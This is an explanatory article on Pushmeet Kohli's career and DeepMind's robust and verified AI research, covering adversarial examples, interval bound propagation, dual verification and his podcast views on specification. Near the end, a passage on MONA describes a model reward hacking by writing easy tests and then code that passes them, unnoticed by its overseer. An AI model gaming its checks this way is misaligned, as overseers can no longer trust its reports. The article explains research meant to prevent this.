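# Pushmeet Kohli's work and views on reliable AI at DeepMind

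## Kohli's career and the idea of a specification

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. He joined DeepMind in 2017 and founded its research group on robust and verified machine learning, which looked for ways to find failures in AI systems before deployment and, where possible, prove that a given failure cannot happen. By June 2019 he was also running the laboratory's science programme, best known for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

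Much of this work centres on the specification, a statement of how a system's outputs must relate to its inputs. The rules of arithmetic are a complete specification for a pocket calculator. A program that recognises animals in photographs has no complete specification, because nobody can write down in full what makes a picture a picture of a sloth. Developers instead train such a program on examples and then have to find out what it learned.

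### From formal methods to computer vision

Kohli grew up in Dehradun and studied computer science at the National Institute of Technology in Warangal. In the podcast interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he says that a good teacher of automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines, drew him towards formal methods. In this field, researchers state mathematically what a system must do and then try to prove that it does it, for instance that a program can never get stuck in an endless loop. His department nominated him for an internship at Microsoft Research without telling him, and he found out from an email proposing an interview that night. He ended up in Redmond with a group he ranks among the best formal-methods teams in the world.

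He had not planned to do a doctorate until his colleagues there talked him into it. A Microsoft researcher who was leaving for a professorship offered him a place, and in 2007 Kohli completed his thesis, *Minimizing Dynamic and Higher Order Energy Functions using Graph Cuts*, at Oxford Brookes University under Philip Torr, whose Torr Vision Group lists him among its graduated students. The thesis won the British Machine Vision Association's Sullivan prize, according to *Dr Pushmeet Kohli*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

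The title is easier to follow with a small example. Suppose a program must separate a person from the background by giving each pixel *i* a label *x_i*, either 0 or 1. An energy function puts a price on every possible labelling:

E(x) = Σ θ_i(x_i) + Σ θ_ij(x_i, x_j)

The first sum is larger when pixels have labels that suit their colours badly. The second is larger when neighbouring pixels have different labels, which discourages ragged outlines. To find the labelling with the lowest total, the algorithm treats the pixels as junctions in a network of pipes and looks for the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that must be cut to stop water flowing from one end to the other. For a large class of two-label problems, this gives the exact optimum. "Dynamic" energies change a little between steps, such as video frames, so the algorithm can reuse earlier work. "Higher order" energies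 include terms that depend on groups of more than two pixels.

A graph cut also comes with a certificate that no better labelling exists. The greatest flow the pipes can carry equals the total capacity of the smallest cut, so finding both proves that the cut is optimal. Mathematicians call this pairing of two problems duality. Kohli's DeepMind group later used a related idea to bound how badly a neural network could break a rule, as Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post on DeepMind's site.

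### Two projects at Microsoft Research

Kohli spent about a decade at Microsoft Research and finished as director of research of its Cognition group. His work there ranged from computer graphics to game theory. He singles out Kinect, the depth camera that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies, as his first serious encounter with large models trained directly on labelled data.

*Key Developments in Human Pose Estimation for Kinect* (Kohli and Shotton, 2012) traces the work to the summer of 2008, when an Xbox team showed Microsoft's Cambridge researchers a prototype that tracked a player's body from frame to frame. The player had to strike a set pose to start it, and it usually lost track after a few frames. The Xbox team wanted a system that estimated the pose from each image separately, using a fraction of the console's computing power.

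The researchers' method labels each pixel of a depth image as one of 31 body parts. A depth image records how far away each point is, and a set of decision trees assigns the label by comparing the depths of a few nearby pixels. Clusters of pixels with the same label then indicate where the joints are. Kohli was not an author of the 2011 paper that introduced this method, but he co-authored two of the follow-up papers. In one of them, each pixel contributes a direct estimate of the joint positions, so the system can place an elbow hidden behind the body.

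Training the trees raised a problem that recurs throughout Kohli's later work. The examples have to cover what the system will encounter in people's living rooms, and the number of possible poses grows exponentially with the number of joints. *Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, a journal paper by Shotton, Girshick and colleagues on which Kohli is eighth of eleven authors, describes how the team dealt with it. They recorded about 500,000 frames of actors driving, dancing, kicking and so on, and discarded near-duplicates until some 100,000 dissimilar poses remained. A rendering program then applied those poses to 15 body models, from child to adult, and randomly varied hair, clothing, height, weight, camera angle and sensor noise.

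Besides producing more examples, the randomness was also meant to keep the trees from learning accidental patterns. If every thin figure in the data wore a hat, the trees could learn to connect thinness with hats, and no example would correct the mistake. The team also repeated a cycle of training, testing, finding the kinds of pose the data had missed, and recording more. Because the trees look only at a pixel's neighbourhood, they could still handle a new pose correctly if it was made of familiar local arrangements. The system worked well enough to ship, but it came with no guarantee. Kohli and Shotton close their chapter by asking how to get reliable estimates for every person in every pose.

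Kinect's researchers used a renderer to turn known scenes into training pictures. *Picture*, a programming language from 2015, works in the opposite direction, from a picture back to the scene. It is a probabilistic programming language, which means that its programs make random choices and the system can reason about which choices led to a given result. Kohli, then at Microsoft, was the second author of the *Picture* paper (Kulkarni et al., 2015), and his three co-authors were at MIT.

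Take their program for faces. Left to run freely, it draws random numbers for the shape and texture of the nose, eyes, lips and outline, picks a camera position and a light, and renders a face that belongs to nobody. To analyse a photograph, the user fixes the photograph as the program's output and asks which random choices could have produced it. In simplified form the system applies Bayes' rule:

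P(scene | photograph) ∝ P(scene) × P(photograph | rendering of the scene)

The first factor on the right measures how plausible the scene is independent of the photograph, and the second measures how well the scene's rendering matches the photograph. The system starts from a guess, alters some of the choices, renders again, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours plausible scenes and good matches. It can compare the rendering with the photograph pixel by pixel, or it can compare outlines or features that a neural network extracts.

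A face in this program has eight sets of about 100 interlinked numbers, so blind search is slow. The researchers ran the program about 100,000 times in advance and stored the numbers from each run with the image they produced. For a new photograph, they used the stored cases that most resembled it to suggest starting points. This made the search faster and more accurate.

They tested a similar program for body pose on about 50 images, many showing seated people with hidden limbs. When the program allowed knees to bend only in natural ways, it located body parts more accurately than a standard detector trained directly on images. Most of its failures involved arms. The comparison favoured the program because the researchers picked images that suited a method built on a body model. The detector was also much faster. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at CVPR 2015, a leading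 computer vision conference.

*Picture* let a programmer write down how knees bend, which had been only implicit in the Kinect system's thousands of recorded poses. That is a step towards a specification, although a written assumption about the scene is still far from a proof that the answer is right.

### DeepMind: robustness first, then science as well

Soon after he arrived at DeepMind in 2017, Kohli set up what a 2023 TIME profile calls the Safe and Reliable AI team. The group has had several names. The March 2019 post by Kohli and colleagues lists seven members of a "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group". A 2021 talk abstract on the Los Alamos National Laboratory website refers to the Robust and Verified AI team, and by 2023 the name was Responsible and Reliable AI.

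The Robust and Verified AI team worked on systems that people were already deploying or soon would be. DeepMind had a separate technical AGI safety team for the problems of much more powerful future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could in principle take on any problem. In 2019, Kohli called the two teams sister teams that shared techniques and worked closely together.

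In the same interview he said he had recently taken charge of the science programme too. He kept leading the robustness work. A speaker page for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference lists him as head of research for "AI for Science, Robustness and Reliability", and TIME reported in 2023 that he was leading both teams, at least four years after he first held both jobs.

By mid-2026, Kohli was Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and vice president of research at Google DeepMind, according to his Google Research profile, *Pushmeet Kohli*. The profile says he founded and leads the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, which works on subjects including biology, fusion, mathematics and cybersecurity. It does not mention the robustness team. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became its chair and handed its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu. The messages to staff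 in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announce no change to Kohli's position.

### What a specification is, and what a proof would add

An image classifier illustrates the robustness team's goal. It takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a label with a confidence. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting the numbers until its outputs match those labels.

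For Kohli and colleagues, a specification is a relationship that has to hold between a network's inputs and its outputs, and a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with it. The training set fits this definition. Write *f* for the classifier, and suppose there are *n* training pictures *x_1* to *x_n* with labels *y_1* to *y_n*. The training set then requires that

f(x_i) = y_i for every i from 1 to n.

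This is easy to check by running the classifier on the *n* pictures and comparing its answers with the labels. But it is only a partial specification, because it leaves some of the wanted behaviour unstated. A table that stored the *n* pictures with their labels and answered "sloth" to everything else would satisfy it but be useless for classifying new pictures.

Developers want a classifier to generalise, which means behaving correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. They usually measure this by holding back some labelled pictures, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the held-back ones. This exposes a program that has only memorised its training pictures in a lookup table. But it estimates average performance on pictures like those in the test set, and a classifier with an excellent average can still fail in ways that no ordinary test picture reveals.

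In an example from the DeepMind post, a classifier labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078 makes the classifier label it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, 0.0078 is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Random noise of the same strength would rarely have this effect, because the attacker calculates which direction to change each pixel so that the many tiny changes add up.

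Nothing in the training set forbids this behaviour, because the altered photograph was not in it. To call it a bug in the post's sense, somebody has to write down the missing requirement. If *x* is the original sloth photograph, one version is:

f(x′) = "sloth" for every picture x′ that differs from x by at most 0.0078 in each pixel.

This specification requires only that changes too small to see leave the answer the same, and people can agree on that without defining a sloth. The post mentions other properties that could serve as specifications, such as safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, or a requirement that predictions obey the laws of physics.

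Checking the new requirement is much harder than checking the old one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. If each number can move by up to two steps in either direction, it has five possible values, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 105,000 different pictures around a single photograph, far too many for any computer to try. A tester can instead search for the worst ones rather than sample at random, and one misclassified picture is enough to show that the specification fails. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the specification holds, because a better search might have succeeded.

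Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification on all inputs in a given set. The verifier calculates limits on the outputs the classifier could produce for the whole set of permitted pictures, rather than testing them one at a time. Interval bound propagation, one of the team's main tools, calculates these limits layer by layer. If even the least favourable output within the limits still gives "sloth", the set contains no adversarial examples.

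Such a proof covers exactly what the specification covers. It does not cover a new photograph of the same animal from the other side, or the original photograph with a leaf across the animal's face. A classifier that labeled every picture "sloth" would also provably meet the specification, so the requirement is useful only if the classifier also labels ordinary pictures correctly.

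## Testing, training and proof in DeepMind's robustness research

In March 2019, Kohli and colleagues divided the robustness team's programme into three tasks: searching for inputs on which a model breaks its specification, training models to satisfy the specification, and proving that they do. Researchers including Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham led the papers behind the programme. Kohli is listed last on them, the usual place for the head of a group.

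### Searching for rare failures

Random testing takes many trials when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough.

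The researchers worked with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One type of agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell. The tester chooses the starting condition of each run, or episode, which is the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the humanoid. Chance affects what happens next, so every starting condition *x* has some probability of failure, *f(x)*. A tester who knew *f* would start the agent where *f* is highest.

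Because *f* was unknown, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. A good agent rarely fails, which leaves few failures to learn from. One finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken about 300,000. Partly trained versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained the network on records of those episodes, with the stage of training as an extra input. The network only had to rank the starting conditions well, not estimate the finished agent's failure rate accurately. The search then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

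Across five driving agents, the guided search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000. This cut the humanoid search from 77 hours of computing time to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing had a fair chance of finding no falls even if it ran for as long as the training.

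A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This usually beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to cope with those conditions but could still fall from others.

Looking for trouble on purpose makes an agent seem worse than it is, so the researchers needed a correction to estimate the true failure rate. If the search picks some starting condition ten times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there should count for only a tenth. Over *n* episodes the estimate is

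failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ C_t · p(x_t)/q(x_t)

where *C_t* is 1 if episode *t* failed and 0 otherwise, *p* is the normal probability of the starting condition, and *q* is the probability with which the search picks it. The estimate is right on average even with a poor predictor, as long as the search never rules out a condition from which the agent could fail. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

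This method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as weaker earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may rate dangerous conditions as safe, and with a limited number of episodes the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. That is a sensible precaution, but random tests will miss a new weakness if it causes failures too rarely.

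Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for maze layouts that would make agents fail. The agents saw each maze from the inside and, on average, found the goal about as well as people do, but on some of the mazes from the search they failed to find it at all. These mazes were not especially intricate, and Kohli and colleagues report that the agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls. When one agent failed on a maze, others tended to fail on it too, including agents with a quite different architecture, so the cause is probably how the agents were trained or what they were trained on, rather than a quirk of one network.

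### Training with interval bounds

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a standard attack tried to make a network misclassify a handwritten 8 by altering the image. The attack failed in ten attempts of 200 steps each, but an exhaustive search then found an alteration of the same size that the network classified as a 2. A developer who trains a network to resist one attack therefore cannot be sure that it resists a better one.

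Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a calculated limit that holds for every possible attack. Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input, described by its centre and its radius, and works out the range of every number in the network. If a layer computes *Wx + b*, then

new centre = W · centre + b
new radius = |W| · radius

where |W| is the matrix *W* without its minus signs. The signs drop out because each input can move in whichever direction does the most harm. Between such layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range.

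A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
m = h1 − 0.5·h2

Suppose the specification requires the margin *m* to stay positive. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5 and *m* is 0.25. Let each input vary by up to 0.1. Both expressions in brackets then have centre 0.5 and radius 0.2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst combination is h1 = 0.3 with h2 = 0.7, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the method cannot prove that *m* stays positive.

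In fact *m* stays positive. h1 falls to 0.3 only when x1 is 0.9, and h2 rises to 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1, so the two cannot happen together. The true minimum is 0.05, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6. The method misses this because it treats the hidden units as independent. If the inputs vary by only 0.05, both units lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinarily trained network the bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues got round this by making the bounds part of what the network trains on. Training minimises a mixed loss:

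L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec

L_fit is the usual penalty for mislabelling a training picture. L_spec is the same penalty in the worst case the bounds allow, where the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. κ sets the balance between the two penalties. The bounds depend on the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

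The training schedule mattered a great deal. Training starts with κ = 1 and an allowed change of zero, which is ordinary training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this phase lasts 2,000 of the 60,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, κ falls to its final value (the researchers tried 0.5 and 0 and kept the better result) and the allowed change grows to its target. When they didn't increase the allowed change gradually on a hard version of the MNIST task, no network got beyond 11.35% accuracy, about the same as calling every digit a 1.

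The researchers measured the results by verified error, the share of test pictures that the network gets wrong unaltered or for which a method cannot prove that the network resists every allowed change. An exact solver had ten minutes for each picture, with a faster approximate method as a fallback. If neither could reach an answer, the picture counted as an error. CIFAR-10, the other main dataset, consists of small colour photographs in ten categories. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

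| Dataset | Allowed change per pixel | Error without changes | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues reported that the previous best verified error was 19.32% on MNIST with changes of 0.3, and 78.22% on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255. For the smaller CIFAR-10 changes, a rival method was still ahead with 46.11%. The interval bounds had also become surprisingly tight. On their own, they gave a verified error of 8.21% on MNIST at 0.3, close to the exact solver's 8.05%.

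Training for the guarantee also made the CIFAR-10 network less accurate on unaltered photographs. At 8/255, it mislabelled half of them, while an ordinarily trained network mislabelled about 17%. On ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 categories, the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and allowed changes of only 1/255. Verified error was 93.87%, so they could prove robustness for about 6% of the pictures. This was the first such result on ImageNet that was better than guessing, though the classifier was still too weak for practical use.

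### Bounding the largest violation

Many developers will want to check a network they have already trained in the usual way. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) consider the largest violation of the specification that any permitted input could cause. If it is below zero, every permitted input satisfies the specification. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network, but a proof only needs an upper bound that is below zero.

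To get one, they used duality, the same kind of pairing that certifies a graph cut in Kohli's thesis. In the small network above, the violation is −m, or −h1 + 0.5·h2. Write z1 and z2 for the numbers that go into the two ReLUs. The method lets z1 and z2 take any values in their ranges, whether or not they match the inputs, and attaches a price to each mismatch:

−ReLU(z1) + 0.5·ReLU(z2) + μ1·(z1 − (x1 − x2)) + μ2·(z2 − (x1 + x2 − 1))

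For any real run of the network, both mismatches are zero, so the multipliers μ1 and μ2 have no effect and the expression equals the actual violation. Its maximum over all combinations, real and unreal, is therefore at least the largest actual violation, whatever the values of μ1 and μ2.

With inputs varying by 0.1 and μ1 and μ2 both set to zero, the maximum is 0.05, which only shows that *m* is at least −0.05, the same result that interval bound propagation gave. With μ1 = 1 and μ2 = −0.5, z1 and z2 cancel out and leave −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5, which is never more than −0.05. So *m* is always at least 0.05, which proves the property that interval bound propagation could not.

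A real network has a multiplier for every connection between one layer's numbers and the next, and the algorithm adjusts them all to bring the limit down. Users can stop it at any time and still have a valid limit. The method is sound, meaning it never proves anything false, but incomplete. In the example, both ReLUs stay switched on throughout the permitted range, so the network behaves like a simple linear formula and the best multipliers give the exact answer. When a ReLU can be on for some permitted inputs and off for others, even the best multipliers may leave a gap between the limit and the exact answer. A failed proof could then mean that a violation exists, or only that the limit is too loose.

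Dvijotham and colleagues also tried specifications that had little to do with altered pictures. One network predicted each day whether a GitHub project would pass 40 contributions within 250 days, and they bounded how often its prediction could flip if someone shifted the input data by up to 3%. They also bounded the error in a predicted sum of two handwritten digits when an attacker had to divide a fixed amount of alteration between them. On some small image classifiers, for changes of up to about two brightness steps, the proved limit on the error rate nearly matched the rate a real attack achieved. Their bounds for CIFAR-10 were the first useful ones that they knew of, though they describe the model's quality as "rather poor".

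In *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018), much the same group used the dual method during training, with a second network choosing the dual variables. Gowal and colleagues report that this gave a verified error of 73.33% on CIFAR-10 for changes of 0.03, while the cruder interval method reached 67.96% for slightly larger changes. They attribute the lower error to speed. Calculating interval bounds takes little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network, so the researchers could train larger networks and tune them more thoroughly.

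### Handing difficult scans to a clinician

A hospital usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software it buys, and there is no complete specification of a tumour. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model without changing the model itself. Kohli co-authored the accompanying paper in *Nature Medicine*.

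CoDoC learns from past cases, typically a few hundred. For each case it needs the model's confidence score (from 0 to 1) that disease is present, the clinician's reading, and the correct answer from a biopsy or other follow-up. It does not need the scan. It uses these to estimate the confidence scores at which the model is more accurate than the clinicians. For example, if the model was wrong in 20% of past cases with a score near 0.4 and the clinicians were wrong in 10%, CoDoC would pass a new case with that score to a clinician. In practice it tends to accept the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and pass the cases in between to a clinician.

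On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical process without losing any true positives. In simulations that let the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians had about two-thirds fewer cases to read. These results came from historical records, so they cannot show how clinicians would behave if a machine sent them only the difficult scans. CoDoC also offers no protection in the worst case, because a rule that accepts very confident predictions would let through a mistake like the sloth labelled as a race car.

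NHS studies published in March 2026 tested Google's AI, without CoDoC, as one of the two readers of each mammogram. In a review of scans from 125,000 women, the AI found more cancers and gave fewer false positives than human readers, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026).

### What researchers can verify now

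Kohli and colleagues ended their 2019 post with a wish list that included public verification tools and some standardisation. Both now exist, and research groups have entered their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it.

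The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound. When a bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately. This can close the gap that the dual method leaves, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

The properties now go well beyond small changes to pictures. The competition's format can express safety limits on a network's outputs, and some of the tools can analyse a network that controls a machine, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance over time. At least four of the 2025 tools attempted problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with roughly 138 million parameters, though they did not necessarily solve them.

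Progress in training networks that come with a guarantee looks slower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests seven-layer networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It allows changes of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, sizes that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018. Interval bound propagation is also still in use. It is the subject of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), and in *BernBRS* (November 2026) it supplies the worst-case loss for classifiers of digits, traffic signs and small photographs. The *BernBRS* training schedule also starts with a small allowed change. After each pass through the data, it raises the allowed change by a quarter if the network is robust enough and cuts it by a fifth if not.

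Nothing comparable appears to exist for large language models. The library behind α,β-CROWN can handle Transformers, which most language models use, so the architecture alone does not rule it out. Size is a bigger obstacle, because the bounds loosen with every layer and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would produce an enormous number of cases to split. It is also unclear what to prove, since a limit on the change to each pixel has no obvious equivalent for a sentence, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. One competition entrant, NNV, includes a method that works better on large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Adversarial testing is easier to apply to a language model, since the tester only has to run it and judge the answers, but it offers no proof.

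## Kohli's public case that reliability is part of building AI

In 2019, Kohli already thought that deciding what to prove about an AI system was harder than proving it. He said so in June of that year to Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview that is largely an argument about what safety research is. As Wiblin and Harris record it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machine learning turns a specification into a system.
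2. The specification is usually a set of examples, which leaves some of the wanted behaviour unstated.
3. A useful system also has to do what its developers meant on inputs that the examples don't cover. In other words, it has to generalise.
4. Generalisation is the central problem of machine learning.

Making a system do what people meant is therefore part of making machine learning work, not a separate job for other people.

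Kohli calls machine learning a "translation service". Programmers used to spell out how a computer should do something, but now they give it examples of what they want, and training produces a system that is supposed to do it. The design of the model and the training method determine how the system handles cases the examples don't cover. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across a picture, so it responds to an object in much the same way wherever the object appears. Kohli points out that people can know this without running the network.

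Whether safety and generalisation are one problem depends on what "generalise" means. The usual measure is average accuracy on held-back examples, and the classifier that took a sloth for a race car could still score very well on it. Kohli uses a more demanding definition, that the system behaves consistently with what its developers had in mind. Under that definition, it is almost true by definition that the two are one problem, but research that only raises average accuracy addresses just part of it. When Wiblin asks whether work that makes AI more capable generally makes it safer too, Kohli agrees without qualification, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports.

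Kohli explains why a good average score can mislead. An interviewer can learn a lot about a person from a few questions because both are human and the interviewer knows roughly how people think. The same method works less well on a bird, and it can fail badly on a neural network, which may sort pictures into categories that even experts confuse and still get an adversarial example absurdly wrong.

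### Writing down what people want

Kohli also warned that doing well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not mean that a system has solved the problem behind it. He gave the example of transcribing speech. Machines could already do it quickly and quite accurately, but nobody would rely on one at the United Nations if a wrong word could start a war. The error rate might be the same there as elsewhere, but each error would matter more, and a benchmark that counts wrong words does not measure that difference.

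When Wiblin asks whether anyone will be able to verify the systems people want to use, Kohli replies that "you can only verify what you can specify". He regards verification as a very hard search problem, but researchers have solved hard search problems before. Specification worries him more. Someone who hears that a car is a thing with four wheels may point to a child's scooter. The speaker can then explain that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it, because both already know what "bigger" and "inside" mean. A machine that has only seen inputs paired with outputs may lack these concepts, and Kohli calls examples alone "a very poor form of teaching".

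If a concept has an equation, as addition does, a verifier can compare the equation with what the network computes. The concept of a cat has no equation, so researchers can test whether the system still works when they change the setting or the question, but they can't prove that it always will. They also need to ask people what they want, since no single researcher can define a task for everyone. Kohli therefore considers DeepMind's ethicists, lawyers and communications staff necessary to its research.

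Rohin Shah, who later joined Google DeepMind and now leads AGI safety and alignment there, responded in the Alignment Newsletter, his regular research digest. He liked the comparison between AI and ordinary programming, which had shaped his own thinking. But he wrote that although mistakes could be extremely harmful in both a traffic-light system and a very powerful AI, engineers can probably specify formally what the lights must never do, while nobody can formally specify what people want from the AI. He said this felt like "a qualitative difference from previous problems we've faced". He thought Kohli would disagree, though he wasn't sure why.

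The example of the cat, which Wiblin raised and Kohli accepted, supports Shah's position. Software verification checks a program against a written specification, so it cannot be done without one. A rule that covers only part of the task can still be useful. For example, a carmaker cannot define good driving, but it can require a car to keep a certain distance from pedestrians. Even then, somebody has to specify what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, which is the same problem as in the cat example.

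### Bugs that crash and bugs that don't

Kohli is encouraged by the history of software. Computer scientists proved long ago that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet engineers now have good tools for proving that many particular programs will stop. Decades of testing and verification have also made Windows crash much less often. Neural networks may be easier to analyse than ordinary programs in one respect, because they repeat a few simple operations instead of mixing many kinds.

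He uses the same history to warn developers against leaving a defect in place in the hope that nobody will find it, because either an attacker will find it or ordinary variation in the world will expose it.

Wiblin objects that Windows 98 at least stopped when something went wrong, whereas a learned system may carry on doing the wrong thing until somebody notices. Kohli answers that ordinary software has this problem too, and mentions programs that never finish. That is a weak example, since people usually notice when a program freezes. He is still right that silent failures are not new, since a payroll program can get everyone's tax wrong without any sign of trouble. But an engineer who discovers the payroll error can trace it to a line of code and compare that line with the tax rules. A neural network has no such line, and many of its tasks have no written rules to check against. Part of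 Wiblin's objection therefore still holds, because silent failures are harder to find and explain in a learned system.

### A tax or a seatbelt

Kohli thinks safety work helps developers achieve what they want, whereas many people see it as something developers have to do before they can get on with that. He asks Wiblin to imagine the two of them driving around the world. A driver without a seatbelt will almost certainly complete a one-kilometre trip, but on a trip around the planet, wearing one makes a real difference to whether the driver reaches the end.

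Some invented figures show why. Suppose the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 100,000 for each kilometre, and a seatbelt halves it. Over 40,000 kilometres, the chance of arriving is

without a seatbelt: (1 − 0.00001)^40,000 ≈ 67%
with a seatbelt: (1 − 0.000005)^40,000 ≈ 82%

Over a single kilometre, both figures are above 99.99%. Similarly, a rare failure matters little in a demonstration but a great deal in a product that runs millions of times.

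The written introduction to the episode links Kohli's view to a different comparison, that nobody builds a bridge and then hands it to a separate team of engineers to stop it falling down. Wiblin made the comparison, which he had heard from someone whose name he couldn't remember, and Kohli agreed with it. It is a stronger claim than the seatbelt comparison, because a bridge that falls down has failed as a bridge, whereas a car still runs without seatbelts and the driver will probably be fine on a short trip.

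Wiblin then asks whether it might be better to delay some capabilities work until reliability research catches up. Kohli says it depends on the context. He says anyone who deploys a safety-critical system ought to understand how it behaves, while experiments and proofs of concept can go ahead. This is sensible advice about individual projects, but Wiblin was asking about the order of research across the whole field, and an experiment that harms nobody can still bring a dangerous system closer.

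In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah favours slowing AI progress worldwide if somebody could enforce it, but is less sure that any one company should slow down alone. He also gives what he considers a strong argument against a pause, which is that safety researchers learn more from more capable models. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, dangerous systems might arrive just as soon, and researchers would have had less time to study the models that came before them.

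Whether making AI safer makes it less useful is partly a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. DeepMind's provably robust networks made far more mistakes on ordinary photographs than normal networks did. But Shah said in 2023 that getting models to do good things and not bad things had become the bottleneck to useful products, which is very close to Kohli's position.

MONA, a method Shah described to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It can cheat by writing easy tests and then code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also strengthens the earlier decision to write easy tests. MONA rewards each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. The model then gets no extra reward for easy tests when its code passes, so it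 has no incentive to write them, even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating.

However, an overseer may also mark down a brilliant step they do not understand. A system that learned the board game Go this way might never play better than its teachers. Shah nevertheless guessed that with current models the method would improve performance overall, because the model gets feedback on which steps were good, though it would need much more human input. DeepMind did not test that guess in its paper.

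Safety work also takes engineering time. A company releases one set of model weights that has to follow instructions, run fast, handle many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. In excerpts that Wiblin published from the interview, Shah says that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with several of the others, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. The seatbelt comparison doesn't capture this, since fastening a seatbelt does not affect the engine. It also applies only when the person who takes the precaution is the one who benefits. When an AI system's failures harm other people, its developer has less reason to see safety work as an advantage.

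### From narrow systems to general ones

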